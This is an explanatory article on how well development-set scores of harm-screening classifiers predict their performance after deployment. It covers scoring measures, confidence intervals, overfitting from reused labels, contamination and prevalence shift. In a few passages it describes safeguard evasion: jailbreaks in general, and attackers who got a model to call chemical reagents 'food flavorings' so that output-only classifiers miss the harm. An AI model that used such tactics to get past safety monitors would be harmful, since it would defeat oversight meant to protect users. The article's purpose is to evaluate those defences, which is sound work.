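# Does development-set accuracy predict how harm-screening classifiers perform after deployment?

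## What harm-screening classifiers do and how they are scored before release

A harm-screening classifier is a model that labels an AI system's output as harmful or acceptable. It often reads the user's request along with the output. The company that runs it can block a flagged answer, cut it off midway or send it to a human reviewer. Developers add these classifiers because users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get a chatbot to answer dangerous requests it was trained to refuse.

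Before release, a developer typically has a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples for tuning and evaluating the classifier. After release, the classifier runs on millions of unlabelled outputs. How well the early score predicts performance after release depends on the kind of classifier, where the examples came from and how the developer used them.

### Guard models, prompted classifiers and probes

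A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples, to screen for harm. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is a small one with openly available weights. Its user supplies a text and a yes-or-no question about it, for instance whether the text promotes violence. As Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain, the model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no" and turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

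score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score above 0.5 counts as a flag. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains the question format by saying that no single list of harm categories suits every product, because the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

A prompted classifier needs no special training. The developer writes instructions for a general language model to classify content. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* describes using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, in this way. The application sends a request or an output to Gemini, Gemini returns "safe" or "unsafe", and the application stops if the result is "unsafe".

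Some models combine features of both kinds. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard for screening, but the model also takes a written policy as input each time it runs. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies correctly to the same text. The larger safeguard model got every policy right on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the original model before OpenAI fine-tuned it for screening.

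A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe needs almost no extra computation. Anthropic uses one to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the probe scores every exchange while Claude is still answering, and suspicious exchanges go to a guard model. A weighted combination of the two scores then determines the final decision. Google DeepMind has also put probes into Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were trained and tested.

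Guard models and probes usually return a score, so someone must choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more items that are acceptable. For several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues set theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates on labelled data, with weights of 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false flags on harmless cybersecurity questions.

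A prompted classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no such threshold to adjust, but the wording of its prompt can have a similar effect. Google's sample prompt tells Gemini to answer "safe" when unsure, which tends to produce fewer flags. Results also depend on how a middle category is counted. Alibaba's Qwen Guard sorts texts into safe, unsafe and controversial. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* that counting "controversial" as unsafe, without changing the model, raised the share of harmful texts it caught from 47% to 84% but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 89% to 69%.

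### Requests and outputs

Many published tests concern requests, although the same guard models often screen outputs too. Kramár and colleagues study only requests, as do Harsh and colleagues, who compared 14 guard models. Of the 13 text benchmarks on which Calvi and colleagues scored Shieldstral, four cover only requests, four cover only outputs, and five cover both.

A classifier's score on requests is a poor guide to its score on outputs. A model may refuse a harmful request, which is an acceptable output. Harmful output can also follow a benign request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer becomes a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

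Even a benchmark made of outputs can measure the wrong skill. HaloGuard 2.0 is a guard model that scores an answer piece by piece as the chatbot writes it. Its first version averaged 72.8 out of 100 on six response benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues then gave it pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had largely learned to judge the request instead of the answer. Nearly 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first word or word fragment, so it could do well in training without relying much on the answer.

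A classifier that reads only a model's output can miss harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the request. The classifiers in their paper therefore read the output together with the request.

### Where the labelled examples come from

One source of test data is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, all attempts to extract information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

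Synthetic data come from other language models. For Shieldstral, Calvi and colleagues produced about 4.4 million training examples by having a model rewrite safe texts into unsafe ones.

Public benchmarks are ready-made collections of labelled examples, and many are small. The six English benchmarks in the HaloGuard study range from 400 responses (HarmBench) to 5,978 (SafeRLHF). The share of harmful responses also varies widely, with 16.7% in WildGuardTest and 57.4% in BeaverTails.

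Developers also sample real traffic. Kramár and colleagues used random coding and chat requests, with personal details removed, as examples that should not be flagged. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attacks and the harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Training data are not scarce, and Shieldstral's training set has 54.1 million samples. But developers lack reliable labels for their own policy on their own traffic, where harmful outputs are rare. In a month-long trial on live traffic, Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of queries. If harmful exchanges were about that common, a person reading exchanges at random would have to read about 200,000 to find 100 harmful ones.

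Expert labelling is also expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method as curating thousands of examples by hand, and notes that gathering enough can take a lot of time and money.

Policies also change. When OpenAI ran its new models on a moderation test set from 2022, it had to adapt one policy to account for later changes. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents a set of policies for teenage users, released in March 2026. A model that reads the policy at run time doesn't need retraining when the policy changes, although OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. For both kinds of model, the test set needs new labels for any examples whose correct label changes under the new policy.

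Some benchmark labels are wrong. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard had made on benchmarks. They attributed 66.6% to the model, 19.4% to a mistaken benchmark label and 18.1% to a difference between the benchmark's policy and their own, with some errors counted twice. They judged by their own policy, so the benchmarks' creators might attribute the errors differently. Still, a benchmark score measures agreement with the benchmark's labels, and a few points of it may reflect the labels more than the classifier.

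### Training, development and held-out data

Developers split labelled examples into three sets. They fit the classifier's weights on the training set, then use the development set to make the remaining choices, such as the threshold, the wording of a prompt or which of several candidate models to keep. They use the held-out test set only to score the finished classifier.

Many papers call the development set a "validation set", but they use the term loosely. Kramár and colleagues' validation set is a development set, because they used it to set thresholds and to pick the best of 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, treat "validation set" and "test set" as interchangeable for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, because most researchers had both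 developed and tested their models on its validation images.

A dataset's role therefore depends more on how the developer used it than on its label. A prompted classifier may have no training set of its own, but Google Cloud advises developers to keep revising the prompt until they get the results they expect on their evaluation data, which turns those data into a development set. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the mix of probe and guard model on their test set, though they add that an equal mix did nearly as well.

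HaloGuard's developers, Lenin and colleagues, chose its thresholds on the same six benchmarks they used to report its results. To measure how much this inflated the score, they split each benchmark in half, chose the thresholds on one half and scored the model on the other. The average score was 83.3, compared with 83.6 without the split. They also found that choosing separate thresholds for each benchmark would have inflated the score by about three points.

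However, the split applies only to the choice of thresholds. The developers based HaloGuard's second round of training data partly on its errors on the same benchmarks. They removed copies and near-copies of benchmark items, but neither half was strictly independent of training.

### The scores, worked on one table

Google Cloud recommends testing a filter on separate harmful and benign sets to measure both how much harm it catches and how often it blocks something innocent. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 harmful and 100 acceptable outputs, and it catches 80 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags one acceptable output.

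| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 81 | 119 | 200 |

The usual measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all items labelled correctly | (80 + 99) / 200 | 89.5% |
| Recall | share of harmful items flagged | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of acceptable items flagged | 1 / 100 | 1% |
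| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 80 / 81 | 98.8% |
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | 100 / 200 | 50% |

Guard-model papers often also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is 88.4%. The HaloGuard averages above are F1 scores.

Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they miss harmful prompts and how often they flag acceptable ones. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard had an accuracy of 70.4% and another guard model, DynaGuard, had 71.0%. Qwen Guard caught 84% of the harmful prompts and DynaGuard caught 67%, but Qwen Guard also wrongly flagged about 46% of the acceptable prompts, compared with about 36% for DynaGuard.

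The developer in the example chose a prevalence of 50%. Accuracy and precision both depend on prevalence, so the 98.8% figure applies only to a test set in which half the items are harmful.

The remaining common measure, AUC, is calculated from the scores themselves, without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. In 7,920 of them (80 × 99), the harmful item is above the threshold and the acceptable one is below it, so the harmful item scores higher. In 20 pairs (20 × 1), the acceptable item scores higher. In the other 2,060 pairs, both items are on the same side of the threshold, so their order can't be determined from the table. The AUC could therefore be anywhere from 0.792 to 0.998.

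A classifier with a high AUC ranks the test items well, but it may do so for a bad reason. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cautions that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. HaloGuard's tendency to judge the request is one way a classifier can score well for the wrong reason.

### The parts of a shortfall

Suppose the developer later labels a sample of live traffic and finds a lower score. Recht and colleagues give an identity that splits such a difference into three parts. They wrote it for error rates, but it holds equally for accuracy or recall. Let S be the development set and D the whole population of items from which it came. Let D′ be the traffic that the classifier meets in use and S′ the labelled sample of that traffic. With A for the score on each:

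A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how much better the classifier does on the development examples than on the population they were drawn from, because the developer made choices to suit those examples. The second is the distribution gap, the systematic change in score when the data change from the development population to deployed traffic. The third is sampling error, the chance variation in score that comes from labelling only a sample of traffic.

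The equation is true by construction, since the middle terms cancel. It is useful because it separates the causes. The separation is imperfect because accuracy on a small development set varies with which examples happen to be included, so the first bracket partly reflects chance even when the developer has tuned nothing.

If recall is 80% on the development set, as in the example, and 70% on a sample of live traffic, the ten-point loss can divide in different ways. If true recall is 77% for the development population and 71% for deployed traffic, adaptivity accounts for 3 points, the difference in distribution for 6 and sampling for 1. If the true figures are 72% and 71%, the division is 8, 1 and 1. The developer sees 80% and 70% in both cases. Testing on fresh examples from the original source would reveal about 3 points of the loss in the first case and about 8 in the second.

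## What a small, reused set of labels can show

If a classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful outputs, its true recall may be 77% or 72%, and 100 examples are too few to tell which. When a developer also uses those examples to choose between prompts, thresholds or models, the choice partly reflects which candidate happened to do well on them.

### How far chance can move a score

If the developer drew 100 harmful outputs from the same source many times over, the measured recall would scatter around the true recall p. The standard error gives the typical size of that scatter for n examples:

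standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of p = 80% measured on n = 100 labels, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many labels, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured score, which here gives 72% to 88%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this approximation fails on small evaluations. For one false flag in 100, the formula gives a false-positive rate between −1% and 3%, although a rate can't be negative. With no false flags, the interval shrinks to 0%, although 100 examples can't establish that the true rate is zero. Bowyer and colleagues also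 simulated 80,000 evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. At 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is easy to compute. The Wilson interval contains every possible true value p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the score. For a score of 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%.

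A cautious developer can use the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval when counts are close to zero. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary. For one false flag in 100, it runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from a few hundred to about 54,000 false flags per million acceptable outputs.

When the classifier flags none of n acceptable examples, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on its false-positive rate, p. The chance of seeing no false flags is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero false flags in 100 examples therefore rules out only rates above about 3%. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers at a refusal rate of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below that level, a developer needs about 3,000 acceptable examples with no false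 flags.

F1 needs a different method because it isn't a simple average over examples. Bowyer and colleagues treat the population shares of the four cells in the results table as uncertain, draw thousands of plausible sets of shares, and compute F1 for each. For the running example, which has an F1 of 88.4%, this gives an interval of about 82% to 92%. Many gaps between guard models on published leaderboards are smaller than the width of this interval, although larger benchmarks give narrower intervals.

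### Near-duplicates count for less than they seem

All these formulas assume independent examples, but the examples in harm datasets often aren't independent. A red-teamer may attach one jailbreak to ten different questions, or a language model may rewrite one harmful text ten ways. A classifier that misses one of the ten will probably miss others.

Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of a score:

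design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of examples per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 100 harmful outputs come from 20 jailbreaks with five variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the set carries about as much information as 33 independent examples. The interval for recall widens from 71–87% to about 64–90%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of using fewer templates to generate a test of school mathematics problems. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval hardly changed in width, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

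The penalty depends heavily on ρ, which was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates. For coding tasks grouped by software project, Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04. Drawing 40 of those tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation by about a quarter. Harm datasets could fall anywhere in this range, so a developer has to estimate ρ from earlier results on similar data. A development set with few groups gives a poor estimate. Even with a standard correction, resampling whole templates, intervals from the ten-template sets contained the true score only 85% of the time.

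### The best of 50 equal prompts

Accuracy in the running example is 89.5% on 200 examples. If these are one random sample, the standard error is √(0.895 × 0.105 / 200), or about 2.2 points. Suppose the developer writes 50 prompts for a prompted classifier, all with a true accuracy of 89.5%. Some will score above that by chance, and the developer will keep the one with the highest score.

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) compares this kind of error to a cartoon in which scientists test many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find one that passes the significance test.

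If the prompts' errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all 50 are below x standard errors is Φ(x)⁵⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance for one prompt. This reaches one half at x = 2.20, so half the time the top-scoring prompt scores more than 2.20 standard errors above its true accuracy. The average excess is slightly higher, at 2.25 standard errors, or 4.9 points. On average, the top-scoring prompt gets about 94.4% on the development set and 89.5% on new examples from the same source.

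Real prompts make many of the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two is ρ, each prompt's error can be written as a shared part plus its own part:

error = σ(√ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ)

Here σ is the standard error, and Z₀ and the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part, Z₀, shifts all 50 scores equally, so it doesn't affect which prompt scores highest, and it averages to zero. Only the individual parts, the Zᵢ, contribute to the excess, which is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, that factor is 0.447, and the excess falls from 4.9 to about 2.2 points.

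A general upper limit needs no assumption about correlation. For any positive number t, the average of exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of the k separate averages of exp(t × error), which for normal errors is k · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t is √(2 ln k)/σ, and it gives

expected excess ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

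| Prompts compared | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation 0.8 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points | 6.6 points |

Going from 50 prompts to 100 adds little to the figures in the table, but quadrupling the number of examples halves them. The figures are slightly high for accuracies this close to 100%, where luck can raise a score less than the normal curve implies. If some prompts really are better than others, part of the top-scoring prompt's lead is genuine, but the upper limit still applies because that prompt's error can't exceed the largest error in the group.

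When all the prompts are equally good, picking the luckiest does no harm in use. The developer just expects too much of it.

### Choosing a threshold is also a choice

When a classifier returns a score, each possible threshold is a separate candidate. Neighbouring thresholds differ on only one or two examples, so their errors are highly correlated, and picking the best threshold on a reused set of labels usually inflates accuracy only modestly. For HaloGuard, it inflated average F1 by only 0.3 points.

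The estimated rate of a rare error can be further off. Suppose the developer picks the lowest threshold that flags only one of the 100 acceptable outputs. Their scores divide the scale into 101 gaps, and a new acceptable output from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the gaps lie above the threshold, so the expected false-positive rate on new outputs is 2/101, or about 2%, twice the 1% on the development set.

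Published comparisons sometimes use thresholds chosen on the test data. *GuardNet* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks and similar attacks, ranks models by the highest F1 that each reaches at any threshold on 200 test examples. These scores show what each model could achieve with a perfectly chosen threshold, so a developer who must set the threshold in advance should expect a lower F1.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

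The 50 prompts above existed before the developer saw any score. In practice, a developer tests a prompt, looks at its score, rewrites it and tests again. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it allows much larger errors than testing a fixed set of prompts.

For candidates fixed in advance, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. The chance that any of k scores on n examples is wrong by more than ε is at most

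2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 200 examples and 95% confidence, the bound puts one score within 9.6 percentage points of its true value, all of 50 scores within 13.8 points, and all of 1,000 within 16.3. This margin grows roughly in proportion to √((log k)/n), where k is the number of candidates and n the number of examples, so adding candidates widens it slowly.

When a developer chooses each prompt after seeing earlier scores, the bound has to cover every prompt they might have written in response to every possible score. Accuracy on 200 examples can take 201 values, so k rounds can produce as many as 201ᵏ sequences of scores. The logarithm of that number is proportional to k, so the worst-case error grows like √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. For k = 50 and n = 200, √(k/n) is 0.5, while √((ln k)/n), the rate for prompts fixed in advance, is 0.14. These expressions leave out constant factors,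 so they show how fast the errors grow but don't predict the error in a particular case.

Blum and Hardt describe a simple worst-case attack. Someone who knows nothing about the examples submits many random lists of labels, keeps those that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote of them as the final answer. Each list kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 random labels, the final list scored well on them but no better than chance on another 8,000.

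Harm screening is especially vulnerable to such overfitting because it usually has only two labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of tests needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. They also suggest counting only hard-to-classify examples in n, because the easy ones can be labeled without an attack.

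Ordinary tuning can overfit too. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each and gave them random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half as a training set and half as a holdout. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and passed a minimum size, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated in training into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout. A developer who uses one development set both to select activations for a probe and to score the finished probe makes the same mistake.

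Most developers are not trying to overfit. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) notes that the worst-case bounds assume an adversary and are likely to be extremely pessimistic for real work. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) says that researchers have struggled to state formally what makes ordinary analysts safer. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred competitions. However, an automated prompt optimiser that runs thousands of rounds against a single score may come closer to the worst case than a person does.

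### The reusable holdout

Overfitting to a holdout requires information about it, so one remedy is to release less. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the developer and the holdout. The developer has free access to a training set and submits each candidate to the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. It computes the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout.
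2. If the two differ by less than a tolerance, such as 0.01 plus a little random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the training score is about right, the developer learns only that. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, a property known as differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that this limits overfitting. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout if the budget for detected overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63%.

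The proof holds for a first estimate from any source, so for a prompted classifier, a separate tuning set can replace the training set.

The guarantee requires far more labels than most developers of harm classifiers have. For 50 candidates, an error of at most five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the main theorem require about 5 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings with 10,000 holdout examples. A developer with a few hundred labels can still check the holdout rarely and coarsely, as the method suggests, but can't rely on the theorem.

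*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) explains that the best safeguard depends largely on the number of rounds in which one analysis builds on another. Splitting the data or using the reusable holdout works well for a few rounds, but adding noise to every answer can be better when there are many.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit classifiers and see their scores on a leaderboard. It tracks only the best result so far:

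1. It computes the new classifier's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this beats the previous best by more than a set step, it publishes the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the step, as the new best.
3. Otherwise it publishes the previous best again, so the entrant learns only that the classifier wasn't clearly better.

An error rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, so the bound has to cover only a few possible histories of published scores. With k submissions and n labels, the error of the published best score is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. This bound depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions, but it shrinks more slowly with extra labels than a square-root bound would.

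A second version sets the step automatically. It compares the new classifier with the previous best on each example and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. Suppose the current prompt makes 21 errors on 200 examples. A new prompt that corrects eight of them and introduces four others lowers the error rate by 2.0 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the Ladder publishes the new score. A prompt that corrects seven and introduces five lowers the error rate by only 1.0 point, so the Ladder repeats the old score.

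Blum and Hardt call this automatic test a heuristic because it makes no correction for repeated use. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a real competition, and it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. A developer can apply the same rule by hand, ignoring improvements smaller than about one standard error. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse often does little damage partly because some analysts already work this way.

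### Nested cross-validation

The Ladder and the reusable holdout both need labels that the developer can keep hidden. With only 200 labels, setting many aside is costly. Cross-validation uses every example for both tuning and testing, though never for both at the same time. To choose between 50 prompts, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the 200 examples into five parts and set one part aside.
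2. Compare all 50 prompts on the other four parts and pick the best.
3. Score that prompt on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other parts, choosing afresh each time, and average the five scores.

This is called nested cross-validation when the choice in step 2 also uses cross-validation, as it does for models that need training. The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice. In the example of 50 equal prompts, it would be 89.5% on average, not 94.4%. The developer then makes the final choice using all 200 examples.

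A common shortcut is to choose a classifier's settings once, using all the data, and cross-validate only the chosen settings. Nested cross-validation instead repeats the choice for each fold, using only that fold's training data. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared the two methods on 13 datasets, using a classifier with only two settings to tune. The shortcut gave a lower estimated error rate on all 13. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and on the dataset with the largest difference, the estimated error was 26.3% with the shortcut and 27.5% with nesting.

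Tuning on a small set can also produce a worse classifier. Cawley and Talbot compared a model that used one scale setting for all input features with a version that used a separate setting for each. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the version with separate settings did better on the score used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the single-setting model. The extra settings gave it more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

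Nested cross-validation works only if the developer can repeat every choice without using the held-out examples. This is possible when a program picks from a fixed list of prompts. But if someone read all 200 examples while writing the prompts, the held-out ones have already influenced the wording, so the estimate will still be too high. Variants of the same jailbreak also need to stay in the same part of the data, or the classifier will be tested on near-copies of examples that influenced the choice.

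### Contamination

A score can be too high even if the developer never used it to make a choice. If test examples were in the classifier's training data, which is called contamination, the classifier may be reproducing memorised answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes contamination from optimising towards a benchmark without training on its test examples, for instance by generating similar examples or tuning to its answer format.

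*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled test of how much contamination can raise benchmark scores. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on 15,000 clean examples and another on about 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first, even though it saw slightly fewer examples in total.

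General language models, which underlie prompted classifiers and most guard models, can pick up public test sets during their original training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models (language models before any fine-tuning) on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in a coding benchmark word for word, including reference solutions that were not in its input. When the researchers counted every leaked example as wrong, its average score across all the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. Leakage probably inflated the score by less than that, because the model could have solved some of those examples anyway. None of the benchmarks named in the study concerns harm screening, but public harm benchmarks are also on the internet.

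The evidence on harm classifiers is more ambiguous. *GuardNet* reports that the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 examples it had not seen, so it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation, but the two sets also came from different sources, so a change in the kind of attack may explain some of it. The same doubt applies to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which found a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts and suggested contamination as a possible cause.

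In Recht and colleagues' identity, contamination raises A(S) − A(D), the same term as the adaptivity gap. Testing on new examples from the original source would therefore show how much the two inflate accuracy together, but not how much each contributes. To separate them, a developer needs to know what the classifier was trained on or have development examples that have never been public.

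## How a change in traffic changes the score

A development score free of overfitting and contamination can still be a poor predictor of accuracy after deployment, because the classifier will screen traffic that differs from the development data. The resulting difference in accuracy is the distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′) in Recht and colleagues' identity, and its size depends on what changes in the traffic.

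Each labelled example pairs a text x with a label y. The joint probability P(x, y) describes the population and can be factored as P(y)·P(x|y) or P(x)·P(y|x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies shifts by which factors change. If harmful outputs become rarer but look the same as before, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not (prior probability shift). If users start writing in another language, P(x) changes but the correct label for any given text stays the same (covariate shift). If the developer adopts a new policy, P(y|x) changes (concept shift). People trying to evade the classifier also change the texts, but they do so in response to the classifier, which causes separate problems.

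| What changes | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | Same | Same | Falls as harm becomes rarer | Same |
| Inputs | Up or down | Up or down | Up or down | Up or down |
| Definition of harm | Up or down | Up or down | Up or down | Up or down |
| Attackers adapt | Falls | Little direct effect | Falls | Usually falls |

### When harmful outputs are rarer

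Half of the outputs in the running example's test set are harmful. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 is harmful after deployment, while recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate stays at 1%. A million outputs would then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 acceptable ones.

- Correct flags: 80% of 1,000 = 800
- False flags: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- Precision: 800 / 10,790 = 7.4%
- Accuracy: (800 + 989,010) / 1,000,000 = 99.0%

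Precision has fallen from 98.8% to 7.4%, while accuracy has risen from 89.5% to 99.0%. A classifier that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (r / f)

Here r/f is 80, so a flag multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by 80. If half of all outputs are harmful, the odds that a flagged output is harmful are 80 to 1. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, those odds are about 1 to 12.5. Accuracy is πr + (1 − π)(1 − f), an average of 80% and 99% weighted by the shares of harmful and harmless outputs, so it approaches 99% as harm becomes rarer.

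| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 97.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 44.7% | 98.8% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

Flagging nothing is more accurate than using the classifier whenever the classifier's false flags outnumber its correct ones. In this example, that happens when fewer than 1 in 81 outputs is harmful.

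The 7.4% precision estimate is very uncertain, because the exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Precision in use could therefore be between about 1.5% and 76%, even if the classifier's error rates on both kinds of output haven't changed. Uncertainty about recall matters much less. Varying recall across its interval, from 71% to 87%, changes precision only from 6.6% to 8.0%.

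The developer needs a false-positive rate of about 0.08% for half the flags to be correct at this prevalence. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher takes roughly 3,700 acceptable examples with no false flags. A precision of 7.4% may be fine for a probe that uses little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, but it would be a poor basis for blocking answers outright.

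A classifier with a high AUC can still have low precision when harmful items are rare. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random acceptable one, so it doesn't depend on how common harmful items are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. When its threshold was set for 80% recall and 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, its precision was 7.6%. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, the same calculation would give a precision of 0.4%.

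Accuracy on the development set is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy after deployment. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better, because neither depends on prevalence. A developer can combine them with an estimate of prevalence after deployment to predict precision.

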